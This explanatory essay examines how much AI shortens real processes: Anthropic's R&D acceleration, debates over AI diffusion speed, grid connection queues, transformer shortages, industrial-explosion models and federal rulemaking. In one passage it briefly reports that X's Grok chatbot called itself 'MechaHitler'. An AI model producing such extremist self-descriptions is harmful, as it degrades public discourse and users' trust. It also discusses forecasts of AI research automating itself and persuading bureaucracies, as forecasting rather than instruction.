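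Converting code per engineer into research progress takes several assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, did this for an earlier estimate that Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers once spent half their time on code, AI helps only with code, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other research work is 1, output per researcher rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 2.75-fold. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5-fold, after allowing for AI speeding up routine code more than important code.

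Kwa also argues that an eightfold rise in code is hard to reconcile with a very low σ. If coding and other research could not substitute for each other at all, freeing researchers from all coding would at most double their other work, so useful code could at most double too. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times faster, and researchers would now spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5, twice the GitHub estimate.

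This reasoning assumes that researchers write more code only while it is worth their time, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa acknowledges that people also write code for fun or build tools they barely need. If much of the extra code is like this, the true σ could be lower. Kwa's estimate also compares coding with the rest of a researcher's work, whereas Demirer and colleagues compare the work arriving at each stage with the effort needed there. A researcher can switch from coding to planning experiments more easily than a team can do without a reviewer.

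The October figure makes the conversion less certain. With 45 in place of eight, Kwa's formula gives a 6.7-fold increase in output per researcher if σ is 1, but only a 3.7-fold increase if σ is 0.5. The 3.7-fold increase would require AI to make coding about 550 times faster. It seems more likely that many of the new lines of code are worth less than the old ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates something closer to Anthropic's finished output. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as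 fast wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Kwa, Anthropic had estimated in April that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling.

An engineer at Anthropic produces more than 45 times as much code, while the models improve about twice as fast. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and progress also depends on computing power, which better code can't entirely replace. But the gap is in the same direction as on GitHub. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

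Even so, the doubling is not small, because it applies to the main product of a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate of a doubling also rests largely on benchmark scores, and it drops to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

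Anthropic can change most of its research process without asking anyone outside the company. A city that wants to issue permits faster usually can't change its process alone, because statutes, other agencies and applicants control parts of it. Although the doubling is good evidence of how fast an organization can move when it controls its own process, it is weak evidence about organizations that don't.

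### Offices and the national economy

In customer support, an employee who answers faster may settle the whole matter, so the customer benefits immediately. Most decisions in companies and governments involve more people. Suppose an official uses AI to write a proposal in two hours instead of two days, for a committee that meets once a month. The committee will still decide on the same date unless the proposal is now ready in time for an earlier meeting.

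Hours saved are therefore weak evidence of shorter decision cycles. Larter and Thacker's figure for householder planning applications is more informative because it covers a defined step in a real process, though only one. To measure how long decisions take, a trial would have to record when each application arrived and when the applicant received an answer. It would also have to record how often officials sent applications back, since a fast first answer saves little time if the applicant has to resubmit.

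National statistics, which cover the finished output of every business, show no sign yet of a surge in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

If weak links limit output, AI's effect on the economy should still be small at this stage. Under Jones's assumptions about software, doubling productivity in that work would raise total US output by only about 1 percent, and if the gain arrived over several years, ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it. Low productivity growth is therefore compatible with very large gains in programming, but it's harder to reconcile with AI having already doubled the finished output of most office work.

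Productivity figures also leave out most of the delay applicants experience. They compare output with hours worked, and an application waiting in a queue takes almost no staff time. If an office issued the same number of permits with the same staff but answered each applicant in 30 days instead of 300, its measured productivity would not change.

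## Whether institutions will adopt AI slowly or quickly

Productivity may be growing slowly partly because most organizations still make little use of AI. Some researchers expect widespread use to take decades. Others expect a few powerful organizations to use AI heavily within years, and think those few matter most.

### Adopting AI and becoming faster

Even if AI spreads slowly across institutions, each one can speed up suddenly when it adopts AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 agencies like the one that needs 180 days to launch a service, or 86.4 days with AI drafting and review. If 50 agencies adopt AI each year, the national average falls by less than five days a year and takes 20 years to reach 86.4 days. This slow spread lets society learn from the early adopters, but people who deal with any one agency see its wait fall by about half all at once, perhaps after 19 years without change.

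An organization can also adopt a technology early and stay slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organized and trained workers. Similarly, an office gains little speed from giving every official a chatbot if decisions still wait for a monthly committee meeting.

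### The case for decades

The electricity example comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption and diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, so very fast invention would not make the other stages fast. The stages also affect one another, because developers improve products by seeing how people use them. This process took several decades with earlier general-purpose technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

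A follow-up guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, and should, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing it.

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were later. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and then overcome most of the supposed limits, but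 it also disputes the claim that today's AI is spreading slowly.

### Safety limits and the boldest adopters

Organizations hesitate to use new AI methods where mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Such caution can be sensible. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

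The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest ones set the pace. In 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew it, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. People also use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

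Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like this exaggerate the change. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys evidently counted different uses. Either way, the doctor still decides, and a quick second opinion doesn't shorten the wait for an appointment or a scan.

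Bold adopters push others to adopt AI quickly only where customers can switch to them and no regulator stops them. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason, though they concede the outcome was different for social media. A city's planning office has no competitor within the city, so a bolder office elsewhere puts little direct pressure on it.

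Human approvals may disappear even if institutions adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every AI action will usually fail, because the approver will stop checking carefully or a less safe competitor without approvals will win. They favor audits, live monitoring and automatic shutoffs. If they are right, an office could take 20 years to adopt AI and then immediately stop requiring a person to approve each action.

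### Learning from real cases

AI may also spread slowly because developers must learn from real use, where errors hurt people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's development goes back 20 years because its engineers had to evaluate each stage in field trials. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to drug testing and economic policy, where they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow experiments to expand rapidly. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so some of this learning has to happen separately in each one.

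The AI Futures Project attributes slow adoption to the AI systems themselves, which need more examples than people do to learn a task. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If future systems need as few examples as people do, or fewer, trials that have taken decades may become shorter.

Even after a system has learned a job, an institution may need proof that it is safe. Suppose a benefits agency will let AI decide claims alone only if it makes a disastrous error in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the true error rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no such error in n cases would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 cases. An agency that handles 100 claims a day would therefore need about 300 working days without a disastrous error to be 95 percent confident that the system meets its standard,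 however quickly the system learned the job.

The agency could test the system on old claims in an afternoon, but good results might not carry over to actual use. Epic's tool also did well before it reached hospitals. Each new version of the system might require a new trial. The delay from trials will last only as long as someone insists on trial evidence, because the agency could accept weaker evidence instead.

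### Whether most organizations need to adopt AI

In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military, while most other organizations could lag for years without changing the outcome much. The case is strongest for AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with this.

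The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the formula behind the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025 resembled one that four popular AI models suggested when asked. The administration denied using AI. Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, it saved only some staff work. The tariffs came quickly mainly because the president imposed them without a vote in Congress.

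The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The contracts don't show that commanders decide faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their forecast that adoption will take decades doesn't cover the Defense Department, where hasty decisions could do enormous harm.

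It also doesn't cover attackers. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt it. They hope to limit misuse by building defenses throughout society, which requires many institutions to act.

The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to help AI companies overcome remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The same people would still have to vote on repealing a rule, but a better argument may change their votes. If AI systems became that persuasive, a legal delay could disappear even though the reason for it remained.

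### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times larger by the end.

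Thirteen times the research effort can produce less than 13 times the progress, because extra researchers soon run out of results to work with if experiments can't keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics and computer science, which depend little on slow experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about the people who would have to respond to faster technological change. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions have fixed schedules. They compare the situation to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a regulator's two-year review would span as much change as 20 years do now. AI advisers could help, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would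 still limit good decisions. They therefore want governments to remove needless obstacles to using AI before the acceleration begins.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The essay lists what would still limit progress once intelligence became plentiful:

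- the speed of the outside world, since cells and laboratory animals grow at their own pace;
- missing data;
- problems that are too complex or chaotic to predict;
- constraints from people, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. For example, new laboratory methods might replace some animal experiments, and AI might help improve the clinical trial system. These changes would take longer than the first gains from AI, and some would need the consent of the institutions that AI is meant to speed up.

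A century of inventions could also arrive long before most organizations used them, so this forecast is compatible with slow diffusion. Their arrival would still be dangerous if a few of them were weapons, which can do harm without spreading widely.

### What both camps agreed in November 2025

In November 2025, three members of the AI Futures Project wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI would behave like a normal technology. Industries would hand over tasks gradually as they came to trust AI and built new workflows around it. They defined strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

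Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. When earlier machines took over a task, people moved to other tasks, but strong AGI would be better than people at those too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it could be developed in a laboratory, because they thought it would require long experience in the real world. The three AI Futures Project members expected AI to automate AI research, and their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

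Several things have since happened sooner than both camps expected. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standardized tests for AI systems), possibly including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched that test in March 2026, leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

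They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes a central assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

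The joint essay also describes AI before strong AGI as a tool that can't work alone for long periods. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, with colleagues, saw mounting evidence that agents could work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They wrote this while discussing Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They didn't dismiss the achievement, but they criticized Google for saying it came from a single prompt, since that prompt ran to thousands of lines.

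These results show that both camps underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow. They are weaker evidence about diffusion, because mathematicians can check a proof without a field trial or a permit. None of the six would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still sometimes failed badly at a simple errand such as booking a flight to Paris. That shared expectation matters more to institutions, because an agency has to answer for the worst cases, and a system that performs very well on average can still make errors that no human clerk would make.

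### How much people use AI

People who think AI is spreading fast often cite user counts. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call such comparisons misleading because Instagram becomes useful only once other people join, and Netflix required a subscription. By their account, ChatGPT had grown only to about 200 million users a year later.

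In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. One estimate is that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25 percent more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of work hours to raise productivity by 10 percent.

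People can change which AI models they use quickly when the software selects the model for them. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. An official who already has ChatGPT may therefore start using a much stronger model without the office deciding anything new.

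In 2026 the clearest signs of intensive use came from software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that annualized revenue from Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion. Revenue is a rough measure of intensity, since people rarely keep paying for tools they don't use. The reluctance of METR's developers to work without AI and Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research are also signs of intensive use.

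Change is harder to see elsewhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has AI products to sell, called adoption "surprisingly slow" compared with what is possible, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recount the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average and US unemployment below 5 percent, as one would expect if AI were a normal technology. But these statistics would look much the same if AI had transformed only a few AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects the change to begin.

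### Evidence that would favor each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their forecast, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence against the forecast, and measurements inside institutions would be better. The slow view would gain support if AI's share of work hours outside software stayed low for years while models kept improving, or if hospitals and agencies took as long as ever to get from a first trial to routine use.

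Evidence for fast adoption would include agencies letting AI decide serious cases after short trials, or companies built around AI taking customers from older firms before those firms could adapt. Growth in chatbot accounts would be weak evidence for either fast or slow adoption. So would shorter decision times at organizations that already use AI, because they show the effects of adoption rather than its speed.

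The disagreement about self-improvement may be tested sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

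The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. Their forecasts have also moved in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75 percent. The METR estimate is important evidence, but one surprising result from one company is a weak basis for forecasting a date.

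In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that his framework holds unless a break such as self-improvement occurs. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, how long hospitals, agencies and courts then take to use its successors will show whether he is right about the limits outside the laboratory. If it doesn't arrive, the fast forecast will have been wrong about the date, but that alone won't show that diffusion takes decades.

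## Physical lead times for factories, power and equipment

An organization that adopts AI overnight still has to wait for anything it needs built. Lead time is the time from deciding to build something until it works, and it usually includes design, permits, a queue for scarce equipment, construction and testing. AI can take over much of the design and many of the studies and documents that permits require, and it can help managers schedule crews and deliveries. The rest depends on materials, machines and skilled workers, at least until robots can do the work.

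How much time AI can save also depends on why people are waiting. Better software can shorten a slow engineering study for every applicant. AI can help when a permit is slow because the agency is short of staff, but it can't settle a dispute about whether to build at all. When a factory is at full capacity, faster paperwork doesn't help buyers as a group. If AI let every buyer order three months sooner, the factory would still ship the same number of units a year, and the buyers would wait those three months in its queue.

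### Connecting a power plant to the grid

The developer of a large power plant in the US must ask a grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether existing lines can carry the plant's output and which upgrades the connection would need. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that a typical project completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The laboratory's July 2026 update, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, put the wait at more than five years. The median wait for a signed connection agreement alone was well over three years.

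The wait has begun to shrink. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. All these figures are for power plants and batteries. Data centers, which draw power from the grid, apply separately.

Most requests to connect to the grid never lead to a plant. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating. More than 40 percent of projects drop out even after signing an agreement. Some withdrawals are administrative. In spring 2026 the grid operator PJM, which serves 67 million people in the eastern US, removed 353 old requests that had not moved to its new application process. Other withdrawals cause delays because engineers may have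 to redo studies for the remaining projects.

PJM's *Interconnection Study Statistics* (2026) reports that in one group of applications, 306 projects entered the first round of studies, 216 the second and 130 the third. The main studies in the three rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days respectively, or about 15 months in total. Software that made all three instant would have shortened a five-year path to operation by about a quarter.

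### What automation has done for grid studies

Software has already sped up some of these studies. The Midcontinent grid operator, MISO, once took two years to study a large group of projects by hand. Utility Dive reported that an application from Pearl Street reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results. ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, described a comparison in which the software's results matched MISO's previous analysis 99.2 percent of the time. That figure measures agreement with the older method, which could itself contain errors.

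Yet MISO's applicants are still waiting. RTO Insider's news page *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* (2026) reports that MISO's 2022 and 2023 study groups fell behind schedule again after MISO adopted SUGAR. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, note that MISO automated only the first phase of its studies and that repeated studies remain a problem. Another operator, SPP, studied 340 gigawatts (GW) of projects in two years with the help of automation, but it also redesigned its process, so the software can't be the only reason for that pace.

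More recently, AI agents have begun checking applications to connect to the grid. HyperQ, from Google's sister company Tapestry, checks applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, which used to take weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that the grid operator is using HyperQ on 715 projects and will evaluate its effect as the studies proceed. PJM still expects the whole process to take one to two years.

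Agents could go further and run the engineering studies themselves. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) presents a research system that does this. The paper describes how a language model can produce the right number from memory, or from a study of the wrong state of the grid, which most benchmarks miss because they check only the number. The system therefore gives its agents engineering software for the calculations and requires them to cite evidence for their answers.

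Even if a project's connection study were instant and correct, the later steps would still take time. PJM has signed agreements for 51 GW of plants that aren't operating yet. Many of their developers aren't building, or are waiting for state permits and equipment. Campbell and colleagues find that electrical equipment shortages, grid upgrade construction and local permits now delay projects about as much as the connection process does.

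A grid operator can also shorten the wait for a few projects by putting them first. PJM's new fast track should take about ten months from application to agreement, but it accepts at most ten projects a year, Energy Central reports. The fast track doesn't add capacity to the lines, so a plant on it may use capacity that another project was waiting for.

### Transformers, turbines and factories

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel along high-voltage lines and then reach users safely. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the units that connect power plants to the grid took 144, according to a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in Power Magazine. By May 2026, the wait for the largest units had reached up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

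Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and factories could not keep up. According to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin, manufacturers can't mass-produce large transformers because they must design each one for its site and test it individually. AI could speed up the design, but a buyer would still need a place on the production line. Waits for the smaller, mass-produced transformers that serve neighborhoods peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased.

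Gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had 116 GW of turbines under contract in July 2026, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in reservations, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). It expected to reach a yearly output of 20 GW that summer. At that rate, the contracts would take almost six years to fill. If it expands to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 as planned, they would take about four and a half. Siemens Energy, a competitor, is fully booked until its 2028 fiscal year, according to S&P Global. Companies that plan to generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection may therefore have to wait for turbines.

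Manufacturers could build more capacity, but they risk idle plants if demand falls. According to EUCI, GE Vernova's chief executive said that more than half of the company's 2031 output was already under contract, but that it was too early to judge later years. A forecast that convinced manufacturers that demand would last might shorten the queue for equipment more than any improvement in their paperwork.

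Factory construction times vary greatly by country. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Concrete sets no faster in China than in the West, so much of the Western delay must come from something other than physical limits. Chip factories take longer because they need clean rooms and extremely precise equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

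### One data center

A hypothetical data center needs a new grid connection and large transformers. The 30-month lead time for transformers is close to the average in the Wood Mackenzie survey. The other durations are illustrative.

| Step | Can begin after | Months | Months with instant design and paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decision to build | 4 | 0 |
| Building permit | Design | 8 | 0 |
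| Grid study and agreement | Design | 12 | 0 |
| Wait for transformers | Grid agreement | 30 | 30 |
| Construction of the building | Building permit | 18 | 18 |
| Installation of transformers | Transformers and building ready | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | Installation | 3 | 3 |
| **Total time** | | **52** | **36** |

The total is less than the sum of the steps because the building goes up while the transformers are on order. The building is finished in month 30, but the transformers don't arrive until month 46. The critical path consists of design, the grid study, the transformers, installation and testing. An instant building permit would save no time, because the building would be finished earlier but installation would still depend on the transformers.

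Eliminating the time spent on design and paperwork would save 16 months, or 31 percent. If the transformers took four years, it would still save 16 months, but that would be 23 percent of a 70-month total. The company could also save 16 months without AI by ordering the transformers on the first day, at the risk of needing a different model after the grid study. They would arrive in month 30, just as the building was finished. Instant paperwork would then save no more time, because the transformers would still arrive in that month.

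The example assumes that the existing power lines are sufficient. If the study found that the data center needed a new line, building it could take longer than anything in the table.

### The argument for rapid industrial expansion

All these waits reflect an industry that depends on human workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots, assuming no other new technology. Today there is little point in building far more factories than people can staff. If factories could build robots to staff them, an economy could reinvest most of its output in more factories and robots.

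Binder calculates how fast the whole economy could reproduce itself from two sources: US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and data on the equipment each industry uses. Binder estimates that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

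Today's economy would first have to change what it makes. In a simplified model from Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a share s of national output into an automated sector that grows at a yearly rate g by reinvesting everything it makes. If k is the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g

years. Because s appears inside a logarithm, even a small investment leads to fast growth fairly soon. Investing 13 percent of output doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve.

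A more detailed version of the model covers 71 sectors. Machinery output doubles within months, but energy production, the slowest of the critical sectors, takes about four years to double. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. The model calculates the fastest possible path, as if one planner directed all investment. It doesn't account for real investors competing, misjudging demand and waiting for permits.

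### Mining, energy and machine tools

The most common objection is that robots need metal, and mines take a long time to open. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), an S&P Global study, found that 203 mines that opened between 1990 and 2025 took an average of 14 years from discovery to production. The expected average for 29 mines not yet operating is almost 30 years, largely because of permits. The second average is higher partly because it excludes the quick projects, which have already opened.

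Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely matter. In the technical series, the extra equipment needed to mine poorer metal ores lengthens the doubling time by only about a week. But this reply about cost doesn't address the 14-year delay. A better reply is that developers can start more mines at once. If demand doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, they need to start enough mines to supply eight times today's demand. Those mines could sustain growth later, but until the first opened, the economy would have to rely on existing mines, stockpiles and recycling.

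Energy would slow the expansion more. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. The four-year first doubling of energy production also depends on optimistic construction times. In the model, new capital becomes useful after about four to six months on average, but a large transformer now takes years to arrive. More transformer factories would eventually end that shortage, but building them would also take time. If new capital took a year to become useful and 30 percent of output went into investment, energy production would take nearly seven years to double.

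The third shortage is in the machines and precision parts used to make robots. A humanoid robot needs reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for the force to move a limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes about 3 million of one essential type a year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other buyer took any. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people still run the factories, so output could be higher if robots built robots.

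Wartime production suggests that rapid industrial growth is possible but not immediate. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with vast government funding.

Chip production may be harder to expand than gear production. When this objection came up in a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argued that chips would be a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. An input that makes up a small share of cost can still be hard to do without, as the weak-link argument shows.

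Binder is less worried about tasks that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold increase in a similar case, partly because it doesn't include that movement of workers. Binder's figure depends on workers being able to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician, which also takes time.

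Today's lead times therefore don't refute Binder's long-run forecast, though they make a sudden start unlikely. The forecast also depends on AI and robots that don't exist yet.

### Which harms have to wait for construction

A long lead time can protect people when the harm comes from something not yet built. In June 2025 Ecuador's government issued an environmental license for the Loma Larga gold mine, near an important source of water. Indigenous groups, farmers and local authorities protested, and the government revoked the license in October, before the mine was built. Opponents could see what was planned and had enough influence to stop it.

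New weapons also take time to build, which gives rivals some protection. That protection would weaken in an economy that doubled every year, because a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Some weapons already need little factory construction. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and output grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

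Physical lead times barely slow changes to software, money, records or law. A bank can freeze an account, an agency can strike people from a benefits list, and a legislature can repeal a protection without waiting for new equipment. Existing hardware can also be repurposed quickly. The data center in the example took 52 months to build, but its operator could switch its computers from answering customers to breaking into other companies' networks within minutes. Robots and drones that accept remote instructions can be redirected just as fast. As more of this equipment enters use, construction time protects people less.

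Slow manufacturing can prolong the harm from a cyberattack. An attacker who exploits a software flaw may need only minutes to destroy a large transformer, but the people who depended on it may wait two and a half years or more for a replacement unless the utility has a spare or can reroute the power.

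## Governments that draft rules and review permits with AI

Government rule changes are delayed by paperwork, legal waiting periods and disagreement, not by waits for equipment such as electrical transformers. AI can take over much of the paperwork. How much sooner a rule or permit then takes effect depends on what determines the length of the other steps.

### From draft to legal effect

US federal agencies make most binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, considers the comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposed version and again before it publishes the final one.

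| Step | What sets its length | Who or what can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Staff effort | AI or more staff |
| Agreement among officials on what to require | Political bargaining | Compromise, or an order from above |
| White House review of the proposal | Presidential policy, up to 120 days | The president |
| Public comment | Statute requires it, but the agency usually chooses the length | The agency or Congress |
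| Reading comments and writing the final rule | Staff effort | AI or more staff |
| White House review of the final rule | Presidential policy, up to 120 days | The president |
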